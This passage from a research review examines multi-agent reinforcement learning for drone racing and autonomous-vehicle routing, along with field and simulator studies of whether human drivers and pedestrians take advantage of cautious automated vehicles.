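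On CARLA's own test routes, the Tartu policies scored 29 and 30, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93. They had about a tenth as many parameters and much less training, none of it on CARLA maps. Their scores show that the general method isn't enough to reproduce GIGAFLOW's result, though they don't contradict it.

### League play in drone races

Experiments with physical robots must also deal with sensor noise, air currents and hardware failures. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues at the University of Zurich raced 220-gram drones around a 75-metre course at up to 22 m/s. A race is three laps, or 21 gate passes, and several drones may reach the same narrow gate together. The air a drone pushes downwards can also disturb another drone flying below.

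Their method is league play, in which a policy trains against a varied pool of past and differently trained policies. One drone learns while three opponents stay fixed for that round:

- With probability 75%, the opponents are earlier versions of the learner, which the system saves every 100 rounds. Later versions appear more often, in proportion to $k^{0.9}$ for the $k$-th version, so by the end the 55th is about 37 times as likely as the first.
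- Otherwise they come from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these trained alone for speed and can't observe other drones at all. The other 16 come from a group of four drones that trained together, each with its own network.

Those four drones learned to avoid one another almost perfectly by settling on compatible racing lines. Geles and colleagues then raced each policy against copies of itself, with the same track and number of drones. Average race completion (the share of the race a drone flies before it crashes) fell to about 60%. Each policy had learned its own line and relied on the other drones to keep to theirs, but the copies all flew the same line.

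In the driving studies, policies trained with copies of themselves, and their performance collapsed when they were tested with other partners. Here, policies trained with other partners, and their performance collapsed in the same way when they were tested with copies. The cause is clearer than in BehaviorBench because the new partners were no more reckless than the old ones and differed only in where they were.

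Geles and colleagues compared the training methods in 64,000 simulated four-drone races, drawing the opponents from a mixed pool. Drones that trained alone were the fastest, with an average lap of 4.93 seconds, but failed to finish most races. Drones that trained only against earlier versions of themselves finished about 80% of races, with an average lap of 5.06 seconds. Drones trained through league play finished most often and averaged 4.96 seconds, so the added safety barely slowed them. However, the mixed pool suited league play because it included drones trained alone and drones trained in a group, the two kinds in the league's own fixed pool.

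The paper's main result is that league play halves collisions compared with single-agent training. In races among copies, averaged over different numbers of drones, it reduced the crash rate even more, from 78.0% to 23.3%. But the single-agent drones could not observe their opponents, and in races of four they collided at the first gate 85% of the time, so almost any training with visible opponents should do better. Training against earlier versions of the same policy is a fairer comparison, and with four copies on the track, both that method and league play reached about 90% completion. League play did better than that method with more drones, though its own completion fell to 56% with eight, or about 12 of the 21 gates.

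### Racing a champion

The real races used the policy exactly as it came out of simulation. Against Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss national champion, the results were:

| Race | Number of races | Drones' average completion | Schaepper's average completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 4 | 92% | 58% |

Schaepper finished all ten time trials when flying alone, so the crashes came from racing. Geles and colleagues report that the pilot was usually behind and took increasing risks to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. They conclude that the drones, unlike people, keep their safety margins under pressure.

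The evidence for this is thin. Nine races against one person is a small sample, and a drone that crashed in 45% of its races would still finish five in a row about one time in twenty. The drones were also mostly in front, and Geles and colleagues observe that the risk of collision in a duel almost disappears once one side has a clear lead, since the leader has nobody to avoid. The drones received everyone's exact position from a motion-capture system, while Schaepper flew by an onboard camera. A drone made mid-air contact with the pilot's drone once in the duels and never in the larger races, though two of the autonomous drones collided with each other.

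The drones managed to share a course with a human pilot, Schaepper, at over 70 km/h, although nobody had trained them on human flying. Racing a faster opponent changed the risks Schaepper was willing to take, even though the course stayed the same. The drones' safety record couldn't show this effect, because the pilot suffered most of the harm.

### Frozen partners

In every one of these tests, the policy was frozen, and so were nearly all the other drivers. IDM cars follow a fixed rule, replayed cars follow a fixed path, and SMART and the Aggressive, Normal and Cautious drivers are networks that are no longer training. Only Schaepper could have learned about the opponent from one race to the next, over nine races. None of the experiments shows two systems that are still learning from each other. Partners do change during self-play training, but they are copies that, unlike commuters, learn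 everything the policy learns at the same moment.

In the missing experiment, a team would freeze a trained driving policy, keep training the traffic around it, and count how often the other cars push in front after another billion encounters. The chicken model predicts that they would learn to push in front if the policy always yields. Distelzweig and colleagues ran 100 billion training steps in about 20 hours on eight graphics processors, so computing power is not an obstacle. The team could then retrain the policy on that traffic, freeze it again and repeat, much as a carmaker does with each release.

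## Simulated traffic in which vehicles' goals conflict or change

Route choice is the easiest setting for simulating a population that keeps learning, because commuters make the same decision every morning among mostly the same drivers. The agents in these models lose only time, so the results aren't direct evidence about crashes. But researchers can change the objective of a fleet of AVs and observe how other drivers respond over hundreds of simulated days.

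### Two roads across a river

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, send 1,000 drivers across a river each morning by road A or road B. With $q_A$ and $q_B$ drivers on them, the roads take this many minutes:

$$t_A = 5\left[1 + \left(\frac{q_A}{500}\right)^2\right], \qquad t_B = 15\left[1 + \left(\frac{q_B}{800}\right)^2\right]$$

Road A is short but clogs quickly. If every driver looks for the faster road, traffic shifts until both roads take 16.4 minutes, with about 755 drivers on A and 245 on B. A driver who then moved from A to B would travel for almost the same time but save the others about 20 minutes in total, because one more car adds 22.8 minutes to the others' total travel time on A and only 2.8 on B.

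The best split puts about 597 drivers on A and 403 on B, which lowers the average to 14.8 minutes. If drivers took turns on the slow road, they would all be better off than at the equilibrium. But on any given morning B takes 18.8 minutes and A takes 12.1, so each driver on B is tempted to switch, and selfish learners drift back to the equilibrium of 16.4 minutes.

Each simulated human driver keeps a separate estimate for each road. After a trip, the driver updates the estimate for the road taken, giving 80% weight to the old estimate and 20% to the new experience. Each driver also has a fixed preference for one of the roads and chooses at random on 10% of days. All the drivers learn at the same rate, but *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) points out that real commuters don't. After day 200, a centrally run AV fleet replaces some of the drivers. It predicts the remaining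 humans' choices perfectly before making its own, and those humans keep learning.

A small fleet that minimises its own total travel time sends all its cars down route A, which saves the fleet time but slows the human drivers. Once the fleet makes up more than about 25% of traffic, the human drivers save time too, and more than the fleet does. This happens because a large fleet that crowds route A mostly slows its own cars, so it sends some of them by the longer route.

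Fleets designed to slow human drivers can do so partly because they adapt overnight, while a human driver's estimate of travel time moves only a fifth of the way toward the latest experience with each trip. When such a fleet is large, travel times keep swinging back and forth. Jamróz and colleagues also let drivers switch between driving themselves and joining the fleet, and the fleets that harmed human drivers ended up with the largest market share. The switching model is crude, but it suggests that an operator that kept whichever routing policy attracted the most customers could arrive at a harmful one without intending to.

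### Six goals for one fleet

The AVs in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) learn their best moves instead of calculating them as that fleet does. They drive on the simulated streets of Csömör, a small Hungarian town. For the first 1,000 days, 1,200 human drivers learn their routes, again by moving their travel-time estimates a fifth of the way toward the latest trip's time. AVs then replace 377 of these drivers, and each AV trains its own network by RL. The remaining humans stop learning for 3,000 days while the AVs train, and both groups learn for the last 2,000.

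The table compares travel times at the end with those before the AVs arrived, averaged over three runs. A minus sign means shorter trips.

| What each AV is rewarded for | AVs | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short trip for itself | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Short trips for itself and other AVs | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| A short trip for itself, long ones for humans | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
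| Short trips for itself and for everyone | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Short trips for everyone | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Long trips for humans | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four goals, though defined differently, produced nearly the same results. Under the fifth, AVs were rewarded for reducing everyone's delay but increased it by 7%. This is probably because one car has little effect on an average over all the traffic around it, so the reward carries almost no information about whether the car chose a good route.

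Learning didn't protect the human drivers either. The AVs that tried to delay them were more effective once the humans started adapting again.

### Charging AVs for the delay they cause

A better social reward isolates what one car does to the others. The researchers simulate the day twice, with and without car $i$, and charge it for the difference:

$$r_i = -e_i - \beta\, m_i, \qquad m_i = \sum_{j \ne i}\left(e_j^{\text{with } i} - e_j^{\text{without } i}\right)$$

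Here $e_i$ is the car's own travel time, $m_i$ is the delay it imposes on everyone else, and $\beta$ is the weight on that delay. In the river example, $m_i$ is 22.8 minutes on A and 2.8 on B at the selfish equilibrium. With $\beta = 1$ for every driver, the two roads become equally attractive at exactly the best split. (This resembles social value orientation, with the angle set by the designer.)

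Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, simulated a toy network with 22 drivers and two routes. Where the routes meet, traffic on the shorter one must yield to traffic on the other, which is slightly longer. The human drivers learn for 200 days and settle on the shorter route. Ten of them then become autonomous vehicles, and the other 12 keep their route choices fixed from then on.

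The AVs used one of three algorithms. UCB favours routes that look good or that it has seldom tried, IDQN trains a separate network for each car, and MAPPO is a multi-agent form of PPO that uses a shared evaluator during training. These are average travel times in seconds after training, in traffic without random variation:

| Algorithm | AVs, selfish | AVs, social | Humans, selfish AVs | Humans, social AVs |
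|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 51.7 |

Everyone gains, but the drivers' goals don't conflict in this network. The selfish equilibrium, in which all 22 drivers take the short route, is also the best outcome overall. The selfish AVs failed to learn to take that route because ten cars were experimenting at once and each detour onto the priority route held up others at the junction. In one sampled case, a single AV delayed another by 21 seconds.

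The weight on others was also very large. Psarou and colleagues compress every other driver's delay to a number between −1 and 1, then multiply it by 200. Delaying one car by three seconds therefore counts as much as about 200 seconds of the AV's own time, more than three times the length of the trip. Their proof that the social term does not change the equilibrium assumes that a route change that helps the AV also helps everyone else, which is true on the toy network but not on the two roads across the river.

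On a map of Saint-Arnoult, where the selfish and best outcomes differ, the gains nearly disappeared. Ten of the 111 vehicles were AVs, which trained with UCB for 300 days. With the social term, the total travel time of all 111 fell by 5 seconds out of 27,494, well within the variation between runs. The ten AVs together saved 7.2 seconds, and one car accounted for 7.1 of those.

The evidence from larger networks is more convincing. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt, 40% of them autonomous vehicles (AVs). Selfish AVs lengthened human drivers' trips by 1.7%. A social weight of 0.1 cut that increase to 1.1%, while the AVs kept their gain of nearly 4%. Doubling the weight to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points, reduced the AVs' gain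 by 1.3 percentage points and slowed traffic overall. In theory, a weight of 1 should align each AV's reward with the total, so the AVs probably had trouble learning from the signal or had settled into a poor equilibrium.

Another problem is that owners given the choice would pick the selfish reward over the social one. When only the 10% of AVs with the most influence on traffic had the social reward, their trips became 0.2% longer than before AVs arrived, while the selfish AVs' trips became 4.2% shorter.

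In the Ingolstadt simulation, the human drivers learn for 300 days and then stop, while the AVs train for 10,000 days, or about 27 years of daily trips. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that there is no accurate model of human route choice to train against, and that training in a real city could disrupt traffic as drivers adapt unpredictably.

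### Pedestrians who train alongside the car

Cars and pedestrians also conflict over who waits, and a mistake results in a collision. Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, trained a car and 12 pedestrians together on a small map with two junctions and six crossings. A pedestrian's policy decides only whether to go or wait. Each pedestrian also has a jaywalking tendency $\tau$, drawn between 0 and 1 and hidden from the car. A pedestrian who decides to go jaywalks with probability $0.25\tau$, so even the most reckless use a crossing three times out of four.

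These "personalities" are weighted dice and don't affect what a pedestrian wants. All 12 share one policy and the same rewards:

- +2 for each metre of progress, and +5 for each waypoint reached
- −25 for a collision
- +0.3 for waiting when the car is approaching fast

The car gets rewards for making progress and 50 points for arriving. It loses 50 points for a collision and is also penalized for things like speeding near people in the road. It gets no reward for stopping. The evaluator that guides training gives equal weight to the pedestrians' rewards and the car's, so the two sides' interests are closer than they would be on a street.

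Aryan and colleagues compared this car with one trained alone among scripted pedestrians who never wait, running 500 episodes for each pairing:

| Car | Pedestrians in the test | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | never wait | 65% | 20% |
| Trained alone | co-trained | 65% | 16% |
| Co-trained | never wait | 76% | 16% |
| Co-trained | co-trained | 78% | 14% |

The advertised 30% reduction in collisions is the fall from 20% to 14%, which comes from both a better car and more careful pedestrians. With the same pedestrians, the co-trained car's collision rate is two or four percentage points lower, depending on the pedestrians, and a two-point difference could easily be chance with 500 episodes. The improvement in its success rate is much clearer.

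The pedestrians learned to wait, the opposite of what Millard-Ball expected around AVs. But they received a bonus for waiting and faced a car with no reward for giving way, so the experiment can't show whether people would exploit a car that always stops. The car and pedestrians both learn throughout training, but their behavior is no longer updated during the tests. Aryan and colleagues say they aren't claiming that real pedestrians behave like this, and they offer co-training as a way to generate test scenarios.

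Jaywalkers made 13% of the crossings but were involved in 62% of the collisions, so jaywalking was about 11 times as risky as crossing normally. When Aryan and colleagues removed jaywalking altogether, the collision rate fell only from 16% to 15%, apparently because the car then hit people on the crosswalks instead. When pedestrians jaywalked in half of the crossings, the rate rose to 28%.

### The same goal on different sides of the road

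Changing agents' rewards does not help when they already have the same goal. For example, Hammond and colleagues found that American- and Indian-trained language models blocked an ambulance in 31 of 40 runs. The ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. The left lane is clear if both cars pull right, but both lanes are blocked if one pulls right and the other pulls left.

The specialised training consisted of questions and answers about each country's rules, which GPT-4 wrote and people reviewed. In the test, the models chose from simple moves such as changing lane or holding speed, and a run failed if conflicting moves blocked the ambulance. Neither model could learn from one run to the next, and the test did not simulate a human driver.

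The comparison lacks a useful control, because the baseline models had no special training and Hammond and colleagues don't report pairing two American-trained models with each other. Some of the 31 failures could therefore have happened because fine-tuning made the models worse drivers in general. The clash of conventions still probably explains most of them, because the models often disagreed about which side to take.

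Agents that keep learning may be able to fix such a mismatch, but not quickly enough for an ambulance. Hammond and colleagues cite 2020 work by Köster and others in which RL agents formed conventions and switched between them, even when this worked somewhat against their own objectives.

### Changing the reward partway through

Experiments that change agents' goals during or after training appear to be rare, especially in driving. Experiments with tolls come closest, since a toll changes the cost of each route for drivers who have already formed habits.

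In the river example, a toll on A worth 6.7 minutes of a driver's time produces the best split once everyone has adjusted. A toll two minutes too low would add only about eight seconds to the average trip. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) proves a looser but more general bound. Once sufficiently patient learners have settled down, a wrong toll adds at most about twice its largest error to the average travel time. The operator may not need to know the right toll in advance. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) describes a toll that rises with traffic on the middle of three routes. Under several learning rules and starting points, the simulated drivers abandoned that route, and the average cost of a trip fell from 8.5 to 8.

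These results concern the choices drivers eventually settle on, but those choices can be unstable beforehand. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) used language models to simulate travellers choosing between a free road and a faster toll road. Their choices were still swinging between the two roads after 30 simulated days. However, each of the two versions was run only once, and language models may not learn as commuters do.

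*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of rewards that change during training. It uses simple games in which agents reward or penalise one another to sustain cooperation. In its prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. In MATE, an existing method, agents exchange tokens of fixed value, and a value of 1 is just enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If every payoff doubles, the game is otherwise the same, but the token has to be worth 2.

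Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, has agents compare rewards and adjust them by the difference. A lone defector ends up with the victim's −3 and the victim with the defector's 0, and this swap works whatever the scale of the rewards. They tested DRIVE and MATE in the dilemma and in games of collecting coins and harvesting apples, while rewards grew fivefold, shrank to about 2%, jumped in steps or oscillated. DRIVE kept agents cooperating through the first three changes. When rewards oscillated, cooperation dipped whenever they came close to zero and then recovered quickly. MATE failed to maintain cooperation in nearly every case. Its agents sometimes cooperated less than agents with no incentive scheme, and cooperation did not recover after it dipped.

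All these changes kept the payoffs in the same order, so no agent's goal really changed. A delivery firm that starts paying per parcel does change its drivers' goals, because it makes time more valuable relative to safety. DRIVE also needs agents to report their rewards truthfully, but a driver who wants the gap has little reason to do so.

A learner can also fail because it keeps training on rewards from an old goal. Many RL programs store past experiences with the rewards they earned and reuse them in training. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cooperative team, not in traffic, whose reward weights changed repeatedly during training. The program stored up to 5,000 episodes, so each update averaged over conflicting goals. Training failed even though the changing part of the reward was only about 5% of the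 size of the main reward. The program had stored only the total rewards. If it had stored their components, it could have recomputed the old rewards under the new weights.

Developers can plan a change in vehicles' goals and introduce it slowly. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), every simulated car trains on an ordinary driving reward for 750 million steps. Over the next 250 million, some cars gradually gain a second reward for making their three nearest neighbours less certain of what is happening. As the neighbours adapt, this second reward dwindles, and the cars seeking it have to find new ways to confuse their neighbours.

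## Field studies of how people drive around automated vehicles

Researchers choose how drivers learn in a traffic simulation, so they need field studies to find out how real drivers respond to AVs. The main question is whether people take advantage of cautious AVs, as the game of chicken predicts. Most of the evidence comes from measuring the gap a driver leaves when cutting in (changing lanes into the space in front of another vehicle) and the time headway, which is the number of seconds by which a driver trails the car ahead. Shorter gaps and headways around AVs would be a sign of exploitation, but they can have other causes.

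### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares the gaps drivers leave when they cut in front of Waymo's cars and in front of human drivers. It uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 9.1-second scenes of Waymo's cars and the traffic around them, recorded by those cars. In 25,906 scenes from highways and main roads, the researchers found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human drivers within 75 metres of it. The median gap at the moment of entry, measured from the back of the car cutting in to the front of the car behind, was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 m in front of human drivers.

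| Gap at entry | In front of the AV | In front of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

The shift is real but small. If one cut-in of each kind were picked at random, the one in front of the AV would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time. But the closest cut-ins were rarer in front of the AV.

Speed explains part of the pattern. Drivers who cut in on the AV were travelling at a median of 51.7 km/h, against 37.7 km/h for the other drivers. When Alhuraish and colleagues kept only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40–65 km/h, the median distances were 7.51 m and 9.25 m. A car at 50 km/h covers the difference in an eighth of a second.

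The paper is inconsistent about which car was faster. It says in one place that the AV was at least as fast as the car cutting in 91.4% of the time, but its results table has the car cutting in faster by a median of 6.9 km/h. The table is probably right, because a time to collision exists only when the car behind is catching up, and only 61 of the 706 cases had one. If so, most of the gaps were growing. In front of the AV, a gap of 7.58 m that opens at 6.9 km/h reaches 11.4 m after two seconds. In front of human drivers, a gap of 9.57 m that opens at the median 3.8 km/h reaches 11.7 m. Combining medians is rough, but it suggests that most of the difference disappears within two seconds.

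Some of the other measurements look unreliable. The paper gives 12.10 m as the median of the *smallest* distance during a cut-in on the AV, which can't be right if the distance at entry was 7.58 m. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, just above the detector's minimum of 0.5 seconds, so some of these events may not be complete lane changes.

The comparison with human drivers also has problems. The Waymo car's sensors presumably measured two distant cars less precisely than a car directly in front of it. This imprecision would spread out the gaps recorded for human drivers, producing more very short and very long ones, as in the table. Waymo published the dataset for research on predicting how road users interact, so its scenes may not be representative of ordinary traffic. The analysis also covers only the gaps that drivers accepted, and determining whether they are less selective in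 front of an AV would require data on the gaps they rejected.

### A Cadillac dressed as an AV

*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment for the US Department of Transportation that avoided many of these problems by changing the car's appearance. The same researcher drove a Cadillac around a loop of Maryland motorways 48 times in 2019, wearing sunglasses and keeping mostly to the right-hand lane. The car looked ordinary on 16 trips. On the other 32, it had a roof pod, the words "self-driving" on its sides and back, and an illuminated sign that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF".

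The researcher also changed how the car was driven. On half the trips of each kind, the researcher steered by hand, let the speed vary and drove up to 5 mph over the limit. On the rest, the researcher hid both hands and let Super Cruise, General Motors' driver-assistance system, keep the car in its lane at exactly the speed limit.

Jenness and colleagues counted a close cut-in when a car entered the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead, and tailgating when a car stayed less than a second behind for at least 20 seconds. These percentages follow from their counts:

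| | No signs | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-ins, as a share of cars entering the lane ahead | 11.8% | 12.7% | 14.3% |
| Tailgaters, as a share of following cars | 11.1% | 14.1% | 10.2% |
| Passing drivers who stared for over two seconds | 2.9% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Passing drivers who moved a lane further away | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.3% |

Drivers noticed the signs. They took about 5.5 to 6 seconds to pass the labelled car and about 4.5 to pass the plain one, and people in 28 vehicles took photographs. But neither close cut-ins nor tailgating differed significantly between the two cars. Drivers tailgated significantly less when the sign read ON than when it read OFF, the opposite of what we would expect if they exploited automated cars. They were also no keener to get in front of the labelled car, since about 27 cars per trip entered the lane ahead with or without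 signs.

Close cut-ins made up 13.5% of entries in front of the car labelled "self-driving" and 11.8% in front of the unlabelled one. This difference was not statistically significant, but with samples of this size the label's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 5. The experiment rules out a large increase in close cut-ins, but not a modest one.

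The observer who recorded stares and surprised faces knew which signs the car was carrying, though radar and a camera system recorded tailgating and cut-ins. A more important limitation is that nobody was testing AVs in the Washington area in 2019, so the experiment measured reactions to the signs among drivers most of whom had probably never encountered an AV.

In another study, drivers did react to a disguised car. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, had 18 men encounter a Toyota Prius on a quiet Dutch road in July 2020. The same professional driver always drove the Prius, sometimes with a fake roof sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker on it. Each participant sat parked at the roadside as the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered a hand at the last moment when he would still pull out in front of it. The men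 accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the supposed AV.

The men also responded to what they were told about the car. Partway through, nine of them read a short text that described it as cautious and good at predicting others. Their average gap in front of the car then fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, or from about 98 to 84 metres. A text that warned of the car's failings made no significant difference to the eight who read it.

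Lowering a hand carried no risk, however, and the participants could easily have guessed what the test was about. Twelve of the 18 worked in science, technology or engineering, and the researchers had shown every participant pictures of both versions of the car. When the same men drove behind the Prius, half kept a longer headway behind the "AV" and half a shorter one. The experiment found no significant difference in following, although Alhuraish and colleagues cite it as evidence of shorter headways. The men did pull back in more closely after overtaking the "AV".

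### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to. Jenness and colleagues counted only close cut-ins, about 13% of the cars that entered the lane ahead. Cut-ins under 5 m were about the same share of the Waymo sample and were rarer in front of the AV. Neither study found that AVs attract more of the most dangerous cut-ins. The difference is at middle distances, which the Maryland measure didn't cover.

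People may also respond to how an AV drives rather than to its label. The disguised Cadillac drove the same way with and without its signs, whereas a Waymo car both looks and drives differently from the cars around it. The Maryland data support this only weakly. Close cut-ins made up 13.9% of entries when Super Cruise was driving and 11.9% when the researcher was, a difference that could easily be chance. But holding the speed limit in the right-hand lane is only mildly cautious, and a passing driver can learn little from it about whether the car would back down.

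Another possibility, which Alhuraish and colleagues raise, is that AVs leave large gaps that make it easier for any driver to cut in. This would explain more frequent cut-ins better than closer ones, because a larger gap leaves more room both ahead of the entering car and behind it. It's also unclear how much extra space AVs leave. In *A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Beigi, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a car-following model to 59 automated cars and 59 ordinary ones on American freeways. The preferred headways were 1.53 seconds for the automated cars and 1.46 for the ordinary ones, a difference of about 2 metres at 100 km/h. The recordings come from a collection that includes cars with only partial automation, so Waymo's cars may well leave larger gaps.

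Overtaking might explain the closer cut-ins. A car that keeps to the speed limit gets overtaken, and a driver who has just passed it can pull back in close because the gap is already widening. That would fit the higher speeds of the drivers who cut in on Waymo's cars. These drivers might cut in just as closely on human drivers who keep to the limit, and a comparison with such drivers would test this.

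Finally, the Waymo scenes come from places such as San Francisco and Phoenix, where companies had been testing AVs extensively by 2019. Some drivers in these scenes may have learned what behavior the cars tolerate. The theory of exploitation depends on this explanation, but the recordings aren't enough to distinguish it from the others.

### Following an AV

Studies of car-following have produced a similar finding and dispute. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) reviews the earlier work. In one of the larger comparisons, Wen and colleagues (2022) found in Waymo's recordings that people followed AVs 2.23 seconds behind and human drivers 2.38 seconds behind. Chu and colleagues make a causal claim in the title of their October 2026 paper in *Communications Engineering*, *Automated vehicles drive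 safer but induce riskier behavior in human drivers in car-following scenarios*.

"Induce" is a strong word for any comparison of recorded traffic. Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, used a large set of recordings from Lyft's AVs to test three other reasons why headways might be shorter behind an AV:

- The recordings may catch the two kinds of pair in different situations, for example more steady cruising behind AVs and more stop-and-go traffic behind people.
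- AVs all drive much alike, while human leaders vary.
- AVs accelerate and brake differently, which can change the distance behind them even if the follower's habits stay the same.

Jiao and colleagues sorted the data to compare similar cases and ran simulations, where a researcher can change the lead vehicle without changing the follower. All three mechanisms contributed to the shorter headways. People may still trust AVs more, but we can't infer that from a raw difference in headway.

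Experiments can separate the effect of an AV's appearance from the effect of how it drives. According to Reddy and colleagues, Mahdinia and colleagues (2021) studied people following a car that reproduced an AV's speed profile but was not recognisable as one. The followers' speed varied 19% less than behind a human speed profile, so the AV's smoothness alone changed how they drove. In a field test by Zhao and colleagues (2020), people who believed in AVs followed a recognisable one more closely, while sceptics left a larger gap. Neither group changed its headway when the AV looked like any other car. The two studies had only nine and ten drivers.

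Reddy and colleagues had 47 drivers each drive four times in a simulator. The surrounding cars either looked like AVs or didn't, and drove either like AVs or like people. On the last stretch, the driver followed one car through slow traffic. Drivers kept a standstill distance about 1.3 to 1.6 metres shorter when that car looked like an AV, depending on which of the researchers' two models is used. In one of the models, the distance was even shorter for drivers with more trust in AVs. Neither model showed a clear effect of appearance on the headway drivers kept while moving.

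Driving style had no significant effect on the standstill distance, but this was a weak test because the styles differed only on the earlier parts of the route. On the stretch where the distance was measured, the lead car followed the same kinds of speed profile in every condition, so any effect had to come from drivers' memory of the earlier parts. Getting used to the simulator mattered more than the AV's appearance. On their second and fourth drives, people stopped 2.1 to 2.8 metres closer than on their first.

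*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven vehicles in the same areas and years. If people followed AVs dangerously closely, we would expect the opposite. Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes was 68% lower, so being rear-ended makes up nearly twice as large a share of its crashes as of human drivers' crashes. Jenness and colleagues mention that AVs have a reputation for being hit from behind, which this larger share may help explain.

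The comparison is imperfect because Teoh and colleagues had to judge from written descriptions which of Waymo's crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It also can't show that people keep their distance from AVs, because an AV that brakes gently and early could make up for a driver who follows too closely.

Lane changes by the AV itself, which are more like the merge at the end of a ramp, provide less reassuring evidence. Sharma, He and Chen (2026), in *Introducing the transitional autonomous vehicle lane-changing dataset*, describe two analyses by Ali and colleagues. The earlier one compared 147 lane changes by Waymo's AVs with those of human drivers and found that the AVs took longer and left larger gaps. The later one found that the human driver behind needed to brake harder to avoid a crash when the car moving over was an AV. This could be because the driver sped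 up to close the gap or because the AV entered the lane too slowly.

### Which drivers change, and how many AVs it takes

Averages can hide a minority of drivers who take advantage of AVs. *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026) studied 36 drivers in a simulator as they turned left across traffic and changed lanes, with the share of defensively driven AVs rising from 0 to 75%. As AVs became more common, aggressive drivers made more left turns without yielding and kept less distance when changing lanes. Moderate drivers only reduced their distance in lane changes, and defensive drivers didn't change significantly on either measure.

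A fleet's worst encounters may come from a small group of drivers whose behaviour barely changes the median in field data. Those drivers may act aggressively because they expect the AV to do something odd and want to get past it, rather than because they are confident it will yield. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) reports a web-based experiment, also with 36 drivers, in which aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious and less comfortable with AVs than with human drivers, and were also more likely to choose aggressive actions.

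Drivers also copy the traffic around them, so a fleet of AVs can lead people to leave shorter or longer gaps. Reddy and colleagues describe a simulator study by de Zwart and colleagues (2023) in which the AVs looked like ordinary cars but followed one another more closely than human drivers do. People's median headway fell from 2.09 seconds with no AVs to 1.70 when half the traffic was automated and 1.35 when all of it was. They couldn't have been exploiting the AVs, because they didn't recognise them as automated. In a study by Aramrattana and colleagues (2022), unmarked AVs left longer gaps than human drivers do, and people's headways on the main highway grew from 3 to 3.5 seconds. Near on-ramps, people's headways shrank from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds, possibly because the right-hand lane was more crowded there.

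### Pedestrians

Millard-Ball's prediction was originally about pedestrians, but the crossings Soni and Fox measured included no human-driven car for comparison. Researchers at Chemnitz University of Technology ran several studies of pedestrians and an automated shuttle on one of the university's campuses in July and August 2026, according to idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026).

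In the survey reported in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, pedestrians gave more cautious answers about AVs than about human drivers in every situation but one. The researchers suggest that in this situation, people may have counted on AVs to obey traffic rules more strictly. Millard-Ball's argument rests on that belief, but here it applied to only one situation. A survey also can't show how pedestrians actually behave, for example when they are late.

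### Reaction and learning

None of these studies followed the same drivers over months. The Waymo recordings cover 9.1 seconds of each encounter and don't show whether the driver had met an AV before. Most of the drivers who passed the disguised Cadillac presumably saw it only once. Soni and colleagues' participants met the supposed AV at most six times, and Reddy and colleagues' took part in a single simulator session. Reddy and colleagues call for longer-term research on whether the behaviour they saw lasts.

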